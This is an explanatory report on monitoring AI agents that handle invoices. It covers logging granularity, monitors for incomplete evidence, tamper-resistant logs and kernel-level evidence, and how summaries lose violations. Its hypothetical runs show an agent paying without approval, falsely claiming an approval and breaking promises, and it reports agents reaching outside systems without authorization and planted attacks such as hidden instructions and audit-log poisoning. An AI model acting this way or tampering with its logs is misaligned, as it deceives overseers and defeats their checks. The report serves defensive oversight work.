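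Swapping two neighboring events is a quick test of whether a summary must keep their order. Payments of $200 and $300 total $500 in either order, so a summary can keep only the total. Approving an invoice and then changing its amount leaves it in a different state from changing the amount and then approving it, so the summary must preserve that order in some form. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, give conditions under which variables merged over time still support causal claims, for two series in which each value is a weighted sum of past ones. Those conditions don't transfer directly to approvals, because changing the amount cancels an earlier approval completely instead of adding to it or subtracting from it.

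### Many invoices and rules about amounts

If there are two invoices, the summary "The manager approved an invoice and the agent paid an invoice" has a further problem, because the approval and the payment may concern different ones. Kushwaha and colleagues treat this as a separate type of information loss, in which the summary keeps the events but merges the objects they belong to.

Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, avoid the problem by slicing the record by object and running a small monitor on each slice. For the agent, this means one three-state machine per invoice. A segment's summary then needs one function for each invoice the segment touched, and an invoice without an entry keeps its state. A segment that touched 100 invoices would need 300 bits, or about 40 characters of text, plus the invoice numbers.

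But some events affect many objects at once. In one of Roşu and Chen's examples, a change to a collection of data affects every process stepping through it. "Don't pay this supplier until Monday" also affects all the supplier's invoices, including those that don't appear in the segment. The summary has to keep the instruction itself, or the missing entries will wrongly imply that nothing has changed for those invoices.

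In the machine, any change to the amount cancels the approval, while the stricter wording of the rule requires the paid amount to equal an approved one. If the agent changes an approved $4,800 to $5,300, changes it back and pays $4,800, the machine reports a violation even though the payment satisfies the wording. To follow the wording, the carried state must include the approved amount, so there are as many states as there are amounts.

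For each invoice, a segment's summary needs only two fields: the amount that must already have approval when the segment begins, if any, and the amount that has approval when it ends. Suppose the cut in run A falls right after the approval. The first segment requires no prior approval and ends with $4,800 approved. The second requires prior approval for $5,300. Because these amounts don't match, the overseer can tell that the agent broke the rule without knowing about the change.

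The summary must give the exact amount. A deterministic method for checking whether two parties hold the same $k$-bit value needs $k$ bits of communication, a basic result that *Some Bounds on Communication Complexity of Gap Hamming Distance* (2015) uses in one of its proofs. An amount of up to $10 million, in cents, takes only about 30 bits, so the summarizer can copy it in full. "The approved sum" or "about $5,000" is not enough. If the manager approved a 40-page contract, the summary can instead include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the text, with a negligible risk of error.

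Customer service agents face similar rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call against formal rules while the model is still generating it. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. If the carried state recorded only that a customer had been identified, one customer could see another's order, so it also has to include who the customer is. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although its instructions contained the rule.

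The original payment method may not appear in the agent's earlier tool calls, so Agent-C looks it up in the shop's database at the moment of the refund. A summarizer that runs later needs the value from that moment, because the database may have changed by then.

### Promises still owed

The promise in run D to ask the manager before emailing the supplier can also be modeled as a three-state machine. The restriction is not in force, in force, or broken. The promise puts it in force, the manager's agreement lifts it, and emailing the supplier while it is in force breaks it permanently.

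Splitting the run into segments makes promises harder to check. Before the run starts, we can tell every summarizer that approvals, changes and payments matter. But a summarizer that reads only the sixth segment has no access to the promise about emails that the agent made in the second. The email to the supplier looks routine, so the summarizer will probably leave it out. In principle the segment still has a function from starting states to ending states, but it would need an entry for every promise the agent might have made, and nobody can list them all.

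One solution is to pass a list of open promises from each segment to the next, but then the summarizers can no longer work in parallel. The other is to have the summarizers read everything twice, first to collect the promises from all segments and then to check each segment against the complete list. For the run of 13 million tokens that Pilditch and colleagues examined, a second reading at the same price would cost about another $100, which seems reasonable for keeping the segments independent.

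A promise to do something, such as the agent telling the manager "I'll send you the receipt," needs different treatment. Schneider points out that a similar rule, that a customer who pays must receive the service, isn't a safety property. However long the customer has waited, the service could still come, so there is no step at which the seller breaks the rule. But if the agent promised the receipt by Friday and Friday passes without one, the promise is broken. The end of the run can also serve as a deadline if the agent can't act afterwards.

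Until then, the summary must include the promise's exact wording and deadline, even though nothing has gone wrong. A summarizer told to report notable events could easily omit the promise, because an unsent receipt is not an event.

### What the agent had seen when it spoke

In run C, the agent told a colleague that the manager had approved $5,300, but the manager didn't approve it until an hour later. To judge this, the overseer needs to know both what the agent said and what it had seen by then. If the summary keeps only the statement, run C looks the same as an honest run in which the agent read the approval first. If it keeps only the time of the approval, run C looks the same as a run in which the agent waited and said nothing.

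The history of the company's approval system can't replace a record of what the agent had seen. If the manager approved the amount at 2:00 and the agent told the colleague so at 2:05 without checking, the statement would be true, but the agent would have had no basis for it. Or a faulty tool might have returned "approved" for an invoice that nobody had looked at, and the agent would have passed on false information in good faith.

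If the overseer knows in advance which single kind of claim to check, a small state machine is enough. For approvals, it needs three states: the agent has not yet seen an approval for the current amount, has seen one, or has claimed one without seeing it. But agents can make claims about anything, and a claim determines which earlier observations matter, the reverse of a promise, which determines which later actions matter. Someone summarizing the second segment can't know that the agent will misquote a contract clause it read there when it reaches the ninth.

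It therefore makes sense to first collect the agent's statements from the whole run, and then search the record for what the agent had seen on each subject before making the statement. Agent-C keeps roughly the right record for this, with the inputs, outputs and tool state at every step. A message to a colleague appears in that record only if the agent sends it through a tool.

### Where finite machines stop helping

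Some rules need more than a fixed number of states but still allow short summaries. Suppose the agent's payments to a supplier, minus refunds, may never exceed $20,000. Each segment needs two numbers, the net total $t$ and the highest level $p$ that the total reached within the segment, counting from zero. They combine as follows:

$$t_{12} = t_1 + t_2, \qquad p_{12} = \max(p_1,\ t_1 + p_2)$$

If the agent pays $15,000 and then gets $10,000 back in one segment, the net total $t_1$ is $5,000 and the peak $p_1$ is $15,000. If it pays $12,000 in the next segment, the combined peak is $17,000, which is within the limit. If the segments came in the opposite order, the peak would be $27,000, which is over the limit. An overseer who saw only the net total would miss this violation, because the total is $17,000 in either order.

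For other rules, a summary must carry more information as the run gets longer. To check that the agent never pays the same invoice twice, even with a fresh approval, the summary has to list every invoice the agent has paid, because it could pay any missing one again. *Element Distinctness, Frequency Moments, and Sliding Windows* (2013) cites Ajtai's result that a program that checks a list for repeated items in time proportional to the list's length also needs memory proportional to that length, even if it can reread the list. A list of a thousand invoice numbers still takes up only a few pages. Schneider expected that real security policies would rarely need much memory, and that still looks right for approvals and permissions.

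An overseer watching a run live might also want to know as early as possible that a violation has become unavoidable. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) describes an agent that bookmarks the cheapest concert ticket it has seen. If a rule requires the agent to end up with a particular €100 ticket, bookmarking a cheaper one violates the rule permanently, because the agent will never go back to a more expensive one. No algorithm can always detect such points for rules that compare values over time, even if the arithmetic is simple, but the paper identifies useful classes of rules for which it is possible. This difficulty doesn't arise for a finished run, because there is no future to predict.

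Some rules can't be checked even from the full record. Suppose the agent reads one supplier's confidential price and then negotiates with another. Whether the price influenced its offer depends on what it would have offered without seeing it. Schneider gives this kind of information flow as an example of a policy that can't be judged from a single run, because it concerns how that run compares with other possible runs. The reasoning trace might contain an admission, but the absence of one would prove little.

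The company could rerun the agent without the confidential price and compare the offers, or it could adopt a stricter rule that bars an agent from negotiating once it has read a rival's price. A small state machine can check the stricter rule, much as one can check Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. The rule would also block many negotiations that the price would not have affected, but that may be acceptable when so much depends on the secret.

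### When the verdict should be "cannot tell"

Suppose a summary gives only counts: one approval, one change and one payment. Starting from N, four of the six possible orders end in V and two end in N, so the overseer should answer "cannot tell".

The monitor that Kushwaha and colleagues designed for incomplete records tracks every state the system could be in and reports a violation only when V is the one state left. If the record contains only the counts of payments and approvals for a single invoice, there is no violation when there are no payments. When there are more payments than approvals, there must be a violation, because each payment uses up an approval. In all other cases the overseer cannot tell, so counts alone are never enough to clear a run in which the agent paid anything.

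A monitor of this kind never raises a false alarm, but it misses violations. Kushwaha and colleagues simulated 26 rules for Java programs on random sequences of 5 to 10 events. In the mildest setting, monitoring had a 10% chance of switching off at each event and then missed three events on average. The monitor caught 60% to 95% of violations, depending on the rule. With a 30% chance and gaps of six events on average, it caught 15% to 71%. Agent runs are not random sequences, so the exact figures won't carry over. But the wide range suggests that how many violations a gap hides depends on the rule.

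Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, similarly replace each gap with the set of everything that could have happened during it. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives examples in which a standard monitor instead treats what is visible as everything that happened and returns a definite but wrong verdict, while an extended monitor returns an inconclusive one.

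Better software can't remove the need for a third verdict. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* for violations that show up only when a monitor combines events from several machines. If an attacker blocks the message reporting the last event needed to show a violation, the monitor receives exactly the same messages as it would if that event had never happened. So if it must answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. The argument is the same as for runs A and B, with the received messages in place of the summary.

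Kekatos and colleagues call the worst outcome a *silent false all-clear*, in which the monitor reports that its evidence is complete and that no violation occurred, when one did. In their experiments with a robot swarm directed by a language model, a system that used whatever messages arrived produced three silent false all-clears, while theirs produced none.

In their main setting, missing evidence can hide a violation but can't make one appear, because the events the overseer sees really happened and no other event can cancel them. Under the approval rule, missing evidence can also make a compliant run look like a violation, because "the agent paid without approval" is partly a claim that something did not happen. Run A looks compliant if the record lacks the change of amount, and run B looks like a violation if the record lacks the approval. The overseer therefore needs complete evidence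 both to accuse the agent and to clear it.

To check claims that something did not happen, Kekatos and colleagues number each machine's events and have the machine regularly report its latest number. If events 41 to 58 are all present and none is an approval, there was no approval in that stretch. A summary can keep such claims checkable if it includes the range of event numbers it covers.

Evidence from after a gap can never clear the agent. If the invoice may already be in V, it may still be in V at the end of the run, however well the agent behaves after the gap. Someone has to find out what happened in the gap, which is easier if the verdict states what is missing. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) distinguishes strong compliance, where the record satisfies the rules as it stands, from conditional compliance, where it would satisfy them if certain missing events had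 happened. For the invoice, a conditional verdict might be "compliant if the manager approved $5,300 before the payment", which someone at the company can check quickly.

*Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) discusses ways to estimate the probability of a violation instead. If all six orders of approval, change and payment were equally likely, the probability would be two in three, but an agent that knows the rule will usually ask for approval before it pays. An estimate based on how agents usually behave could help an overseer decide which doubtful runs to open first, but it wouldn't establish whether a manager had approved this $5,300.

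## Choosing how much detail to log

An overseer who has to answer "cannot tell" can often find the answer in the full record, but not if the logging system never kept the missing detail. If the log of run A shows that the manager approved the invoice but not for how much, an overseer can't tell whether the approval covered $5,300, even after reading every line. The company therefore has to choose its *logging granularity* before the run starts, which means deciding how finely the log divides a run into events and which fields it keeps for each.

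### What each level of detail can reveal

The least detailed log records only the result. In runs A to D the supplier received the correct amount, $5,300, so this log doesn't reveal the unauthorized payment in run A, the false statement in run C or the broken promise in run D. It can reveal an unauthorized step only if the end state is forbidden, such as a payment to a supplier the company has blocked.

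A slightly finer log adds the **names of the tools called**, in order. Run A's log reads "request approval, change amount, pay", which looks wrong because no request for approval follows the change. Run B's log reads "change amount, request approval, pay", which looks fine, but the manager may have refused or approved a different invoice. Overseers can use tool names to spot a missing or misplaced step, but can rarely use them to confirm that an agent followed the procedure. Tool names also reveal almost nothing about deception or promises, because an entry like "send message" leaves out what the message said.

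If the log includes **arguments and results**, it shows the $4,800 the manager approved and the $5,300 the agent paid, so the violation in run A is plain. Whether this level exposes deception and broken promises depends on how the agent communicates. If the agent writes to its colleague through an email tool, the text is one of the tool's arguments, and the overseer can compare it with the approvals the agent had received by then. If the agent writes in a chat window, the log may omit the message. The log also omits approvals a manager gives outside the agent's tools, such as by phone.

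The log can also tie each call to the **permission that covered it**, by looking up in the company's approval system who had approved what at that moment. This exposes the violation in run A without any searching, and it includes approvals given outside the agent's tools if someone entered them in the system. The agent shouldn't fill in this part itself, because in run A it could attach the $4,800 approval to the payment and treat the payment as approved. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) recommends that a separate policy layer make each authorization decision and record it, along with the policy version and any human approval. This level of detail doesn't help with run D, and for run C it supplies the time of the approval, which helps only if the overseer also knows what the agent told its colleague.

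Logging **messages and reasoning** exposes the violations in both of those runs, because the agent's messages contain the false statement and the promise. The reasoning trace can help the overseer tell a lie from a mistake, but it is weak evidence of permission because an agent can write "the manager has approved this" and be wrong.

The most detailed logs add **records kept by the operating system or the network**, such as which programs started, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted. These records can reveal unauthorized steps that never appear as tool calls, for example a script that uploads a contract to an outside server. But they would show only that the agent in run D contacted a mail server and that the agent in run C sent its colleague some encrypted data, so a company that collects them still needs the messages.

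### The fewest fields each rule needs

A company with a list of rules can decide what to log by identifying the fields needed to check each rule. Some rules need surprisingly few, as the table shows.

| Rule | Fewest fields |
|---|---|
| Pay only an amount that a manager has already approved for that invoice | Approvals and withdrawals: sequence number, approver, invoice, amount, decision. Payments: sequence number, invoice, amount, result |
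| Never pay the same invoice twice | Invoice and result of each payment |
| Keep payments to a supplier, minus refunds, within $20,000 at all times | Sequence number, supplier, amount and result of each payment and refund |
| Let only the payments agent use the payment tool | Role of the agent, name of the tool |
| Open no website outside an approved list | Address that the tool finally opened |
| Claim no approval that the agent has not seen (run C) | Sequence number and text of each message; sequence number and result of each approval check |
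| Keep promises, such as asking before emailing the supplier (run D) | Sequence number, sender, recipient and text of every message, in both directions |
| Let no tool read files outside the invoice folder | Path of every file opened, and the run it belongs to, from the operating system |

The result field is easy to forget. Without it, a payment that failed and a successful second attempt look like a double payment.

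Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, however many events the log holds. This follows almost directly from their definitions. For example, if a rule depends on payment amounts, a million approvals logged without amounts can't show that any payment complied. Their proposition is slightly too strict, because it treats every listed field as indispensable. A log without amounts can still reveal a payment that had no approval at all.

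An adequate entry for the payment in run A could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and sequence number | Run 0417, event 41 |
| Time | December 1, 2026, 14:06:31 UTC |
| Actor | Payments agent, on the lead agent's instruction |
| Tool | Pay invoice |
| Arguments | Invoice 2291, supplier's account, $5,300.00 |
| Result | Paid, with the bank's reference number |
| Approval identifier | AP-88, recorded as event 17 |
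| Approved by | Accounts manager |
| Approved amount | $4,800.00 |
| Approval withdrawn? | No |
| Policy version | 12 |

A program can detect the violation from this one entry by comparing the two amounts. If a later payment carries the same approval identifier, the program can also detect that the agent has used one approval twice. When the approval system returns nothing, the entry should read "none found" rather than be left blank, because the overseer could not tell from a blank whether the payment was unauthorized or the lookup had failed.

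### Measuring how complete a log is

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log captures an agent's actions. Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant steps that appear in the log at all. Record Fidelity (RF) is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for the steps that do appear:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|S_{cov}|}{|S_{rel}|}, \qquad \mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

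Here $S_{rel}$ is the set of steps that matter for policy, and $S_{cov}$ is the subset of those steps with at least one field in the log. $F_{obs}(s)$ is the set of fields needed to reconstruct what step $s$ did, and $\hat{F}(s)$ is the set of fields kept in the log.

Run A has three relevant steps. Suppose that each takes four fields to reconstruct:

- for the approval: invoice, amount, approver and decision
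- for the change: invoice, old amount, new amount and result
- for the payment: invoice, amount, payee and result

Now suppose the log records the payment in full and the approval without its amount. The change is missing because the agent made it in a spreadsheet that nobody logs. Two of the three steps appear, so ACR is 2/3 (about 0.67). The approval has three of its four fields and the payment has all four, so RF is (3/4 + 4/4) / 2 = 0.875.

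| Log of run A | ACR | RF | What it reveals about the approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without its amount, payment in full | 0.67 | 0.875 | Nothing conclusive |
| The same, with the approved amount | 0.67 | 1 | A definite violation |
| Names of all three tools, in order | 1 | 0 | A probable violation, if there was only one invoice |

The log with a fidelity of zero is better evidence against run A than the one with a fidelity of 0.875. This happens because both measures count steps and fields without regard to which rule needs them. They help show whether a log tends to lose whole events or parts of events, which usually have different causes. For an overseer with a list of rules, a more informative measure in *Auditable Agents* is the share of rules for which the log shows whether the run complied. Nian and colleagues include thresholds on these measures in their definition of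 an auditable system, but give no guidance on how high to set them.

ACR can't be computed from the log alone, because the denominator includes steps missing from the log. A company can measure it on test runs where it knows everything that happened, or compare the log with an independent source. If the bank's statement lists 40 payments by the agent and the log has 38 of them, ACR for payments is 95%. Runs with no relevant steps get a perfect score on both measures by convention, so it's best to leave them out of averages.

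### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A log with all the right fields is of little use if the agent can write or edit it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a framework for auditing agents together with the harness, the software that runs their tool calls and passes messages between them. HarnessAudit takes evidence only from channels that agents "cannot manipulate or anticipate". An agent that reports its own actions can leave one out, by mistake or on purpose, and an agent that knows which steps the overseer will check can behave well only at those steps.

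HarnessAudit keeps the rules hidden from the agents and loads them only after the run has ended. It records every tool call, resource access and message between agents during the run, and takes snapshots of the environment before and after. It logs each action with a sequence number, a time, and the agent's identity and role. The software only adds entries to the log and never changes old ones. An overseer who thinks of a new rule later can apply it to old runs without running the agents again.

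The checks in HarnessAudit use different levels of detail. The checker needs only the agent's role and the tool's name to catch an agent using a forbidden tool, but it needs the call's arguments to catch an agent opening the wrong customer's file with a permitted tool. It uses the sender and recipient to find messages sent to someone outside the permitted channels, and the message text to find leaks of sensitive information.

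Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. Violations rose with the number of actions an agent took. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on task completion (0.74 against 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1) but far lower on staying within its permissions (0.34 against 0.77). The benchmark tests approval rules only lightly, since just 76 of its 3,094 rules about how agents may use resources concern the order of steps or missing authorization.

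Whether agents can alter the evidence depends on the setup. For Claude Code and Codex, HarnessAudit collects events from session files that those programs write to disk. Agents in the benchmark can act only through the tools they receive, but an agent with general command-line access on the same machine might be able to edit these files. A company that uses such agents should send log entries to a separate machine that the agent has no password for.

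Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is chained to the one before it by a cryptographic hash, so altering one entry breaks every later link. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without trusting the company's systems.

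This protection is fast enough for live use. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, checks each call against policy before it runs and writes a signed, chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The system has to sign each record when the event happens, because a later signature can't show whether someone changed the record before it was signed. Even at level 3, the overseer can't be sure that the logging system captured every event.

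### What operating system records add

Tool-call logs can mislead an overseer when a tool does things that aren't in its description. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much it helps to also log requests to the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs go through the kernel to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4,047 sessions, some of which contained planted attacks such as tampered tools or documents with hidden instructions. They recorded kernel requests alongside the evidence overseers usually have: the user's prompt, the tool descriptions, and the transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls.

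Ten detectors, most trained for the task, were then tested on separating malicious sessions from benign ones. The table gives the average score for four of the twelve attack types. A score is the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Type of attack | Transcript, prompt and tool descriptions | Kernel record | Both |
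|---|---|---|---|
| Copying credentials silently into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The transcript was nearly useless for detecting credential theft because it showed neither the reading nor the copying, and a better reader of transcripts couldn't have fixed that. The kernel record did worse on instructions planted in retrieved text, since that attack changes what the agent writes and leaves no distinctive trace in the operating system. The figures for audit logs are less certain because only 11 malicious sessions were of that type.

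On average, adding the kernel record to the usual evidence helped with all twelve types. When King and colleagues tested the detectors on attack families absent from their training data, the combination was still best for seven of the ten families, and the kernel record alone was best for the other three. Collecting the data isn't enough, however. A company that simply switched on Falco, a widely used open-source server monitor, would gain very little, because its default rules scored about 0.57 on the same sessions.

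The twelve types don't include missing approvals or broken promises, and the kernel record would probably do little to expose either. The agent in run A connects to the same bank in the same way as an agent with permission. Kernel evidence is most useful for detecting hidden actions, but the overseer must be able to tell which agent took them. King and colleagues ran every session in its own container, an isolated environment with a separate log. On a shared machine, an overseer might see that some program opened a file without knowing which agent was responsible.

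Network records can reveal a serious violation early enough to limit the damage. Goli reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, monitoring detected unusual data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and staff contained the incident within an hour. Anthropic took much longer to discover that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that by the company's own account, the earliest of three incidents went undetected for roughly three months. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

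### What detailed logs cost to store and read

Suppose the company has 1,000 invoice runs a day, with 20 tool calls in each. An entry like the one for the payment takes roughly 500 bytes, so logging every call takes 10 kilobytes per run and about 1.8 gigabytes over six months. The sessions in the kernel study averaged about 3,500 kernel events each. At an assumed 200 bytes per event, logging those would take 700 kilobytes per run and nearly 130 gigabytes over six months, which still fits on a cheap disk.

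Reading the logs costs more than storing them. At four bytes per token and $8 per million tokens, having a model read the logs from one run would cost 2 cents for the tool calls and $1.40 for the kernel events. For 1,000 runs a day, that is $20 against $1,400. Ordinary programs can filter kernel events cheaply before a model sees them, but someone has to write the filters and deal with the false alarms.

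### Privacy, surveillance and retention

The invoice log also contains information about people, including the supplier's bank details, the terms of a contract, the manager's messages and how long the manager took to approve each amount. A manager who always approves within four seconds is probably not looking at the amounts, so approval times help in judging whether the approval rule works. But the same data would let the employer time everyone who deals with the agent.

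*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites earlier research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met with resistance. Such resistance could leave gaps in the log. If managers start giving approvals by phone to stay out of the log, the overseer loses the evidence needed to check whether the approval rule was followed.

One reply is to limit what each person can see. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for different roles, all linked to the same action identifier and source record. An auditor might see permissions and policy versions, while a supplier who disputes a payment would see only the entry about that payment. The company could also bar managers' superiors from using the log to rate performance. Arrangements that let affected people contest an action seem rare, or at least rarely public. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63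 papers and documents about agent systems and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way for people to contest an action.

Limiting access to logs can also shield the company from scrutiny. Casar complained that because Anthropic had withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents. A reasonable compromise would be to give an independent auditor full access under a duty of confidentiality.

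Another option is to log full detail only for consequential actions. Goli argues that an agent that summarizes public documents needs far less logging than one that can move money or send messages outside the company. The same idea can apply within a run. The log would keep complete entries for payments, changes of amount and outgoing messages, but only an identifier and a hash for each document the agent read.

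If the agent later makes a claim about such a document, the overseer needs the text the agent read. An identifier and a hash are enough if the company still has that version, but not if the source was a web page that has since changed.

A company can reduce this problem with a retention rule that keeps everything for a fixed period, then deletes all but the entries for consequential actions unless someone has flagged the run. The period has to be longer than violations usually take to surface. Anthropic found the false homicide tip after 72 days and its April incident after about three months. In another case that Goli describes, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on June 18, and the agency responsible learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. Keeping full logs for six months would have been enough in all three cases, while a company that deleted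 its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine.

Nian and colleagues also suggest redaction, encryption and hashing, but acknowledge that they haven't established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. If the log replaces an amount with its ordinary hash, anyone can recover the amount by quickly hashing every possible value up to $10 million and looking for the match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the company stores the key separately from the log. A program can still check whether the approved and paid amounts are equal, which is all the approval rule requires.

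### What law and standards require

The EU AI Act's general logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

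Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the provision quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, have the same duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. In both cases, other laws can set a different period, particularly those on personal data. Deployers also have a duty that bears on surveillance. They must inform affected workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

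None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they take effect on August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

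An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, because Annex III doesn't list that use. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specifically require the log to include an approved amount.

Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 will set out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which lists the standard as a final draft. Its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft from May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither was final. The European standard matters more for compliance because, once the EU adopts it as a harmonized standard, providers that follow it can presume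 they meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

Under either standard, a company will probably still have to choose its own log fields. The European draft requires providers to identify the appropriate events through their own risk management, according to VDE, a German technology association. For an agent that pays invoices, someone still has to notice that an approval logged without an amount can't show that a payment was authorized.

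## Writing summaries that keep violations visible

An overseer who reads only a summary of run A will miss the violation if the summarizer leaves out the approved amount, even if the log contains it. Whether the amount stays in the summary depends largely on the summarizer's instructions and on how many times a model condenses the text.

### How Anthropic's hierarchical summarization works

In 2025, Sumers and colleagues described a system in which a model summarizes single interactions and then reports on hundreds of those summaries together. Later work has used this system as a template. The first step alone compresses heavily. For example, a 400-token summary of a 200,000-token interaction is 1/500 the length of the original.

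The model assigns a harm tier to a single interaction or to the overall report, following instructions that define each tier and give examples. Anthropic uses these tiers to choose what goes to human reviewers. A reviewer starts with the overall report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of others.

The random sample is useful because the citations lead only to what the model detected. Sumers and colleagues also told the model to flag overtly harmful use that fit none of their definitions, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

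Anthropic built this system to find misuse by customers. A click farm repeats the same behavior in hundreds of interactions, so the pattern is still visible even if many summaries omit it. An agent may make an unauthorized payment in only one of hundreds of tool calls, so a single omission is enough to hide it.

To catch run A, the summaries would have to include permissions and the order of steps. The harm tiers would also have to refer to process rules, and the citations would have to point to exceptional events, because representative interactions are by definition ordinary.

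*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the method to agents' behavior during training. A model condensed each run from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed 36 of these summaries into a single 10,000-token summary, which left fewer than 300 tokens per run on average. The researchers wanted to know how behavior changed during training, so they kept the summaries numbered by training batch. Similarly, an overseer who cares about the order of approvals and payments has to make sure the summaries preserve it.

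### How a violation drops out

A summarizer can hide the violation in run A without writing a false sentence. The simplest way is to report only the result, as in "The agent paid the supplier the correct amount, $5,300."

Models do seem to have this bias. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models and programs that condense a conversation so that an agent can keep working. On average, they kept only 17% of the constraints that users had imposed, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". Constraints on how to reach an answer were lost most often. These summaries are written for the agent, so the exact rate may not apply to summaries written for overseers, but the preference for goals and next steps probably does.

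Summaries may also hide signs of failure. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), coding agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash worked for an average of 52 turns when a model summarized their history, compared with 44 when software hid old tool outputs instead. The paper suggests that the summaries masked signs that would otherwise have led the agents to stop. This evidence is weak because one of the three models tested showed the opposite pattern.

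**Merging repeated steps** removes the one step that differs from the rest. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues had a model turn each run into a short factual record, called a ledger, before anyone had written the rules to check. In one case, the model merged ten purchases into one line and lost an amount that a spending rule depended on. If run A's payment were one of ten that day, the merged line would read "The agent obtained ten approvals and paid ten invoices".

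A summarizer can also **separate a step from the permission it needed**. Suppose a summary lists "invoice 2291" under approvals and "invoice 2291, $5,300" under payments. Both entries are correct, but the approved amount is missing. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 successful actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. Ledgers written as continuous prose kept that detail in the same entry as the action 71% of the time. Ledgers with fixed sections, written by the same model, did so 30% of the time, or 57% after the researchers trained the writer.

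Leaving out who acted has a similar effect. In one of their benchmarks, both the customers and the agent used tools, and the ledgers often didn't record which of them had taken an action. This caused most of the false alarms for one rule. It could also hide violations. If an agent changed an amount without approval, a reviewer who read "The amount was changed to $5,300" could think a manager had made the change, which would amount to an approval.

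**Losing the order of events** makes runs A and B look the same. A summary organized by topic loses the order almost automatically, because it lists the approvals in one place and the changes in another. Nagarajan and colleagues asked for chronological accounts, but none of the rules they describe depends on order, so their results don't show how often summaries preserve it.

**Softening** happens when a model rewrites an earlier summary. Run A might pass through three levels like this:

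- "The agent paid $5,300, although the manager had approved only $4,800."
- "The agent corrected the amount after approval and paid the invoice."
- "The agent resolved a billing discrepancy."

A single rewording in a summary can remove a limit the user set. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent only to suggest emails for deletion, but the condensed history described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

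### How losses compound

If each of $L$ levels keeps a detail with probability $p$, and the losses are independent, the detail reaches the top with probability

$$P = p^L, \qquad 0.7^3 = 0.343.$$

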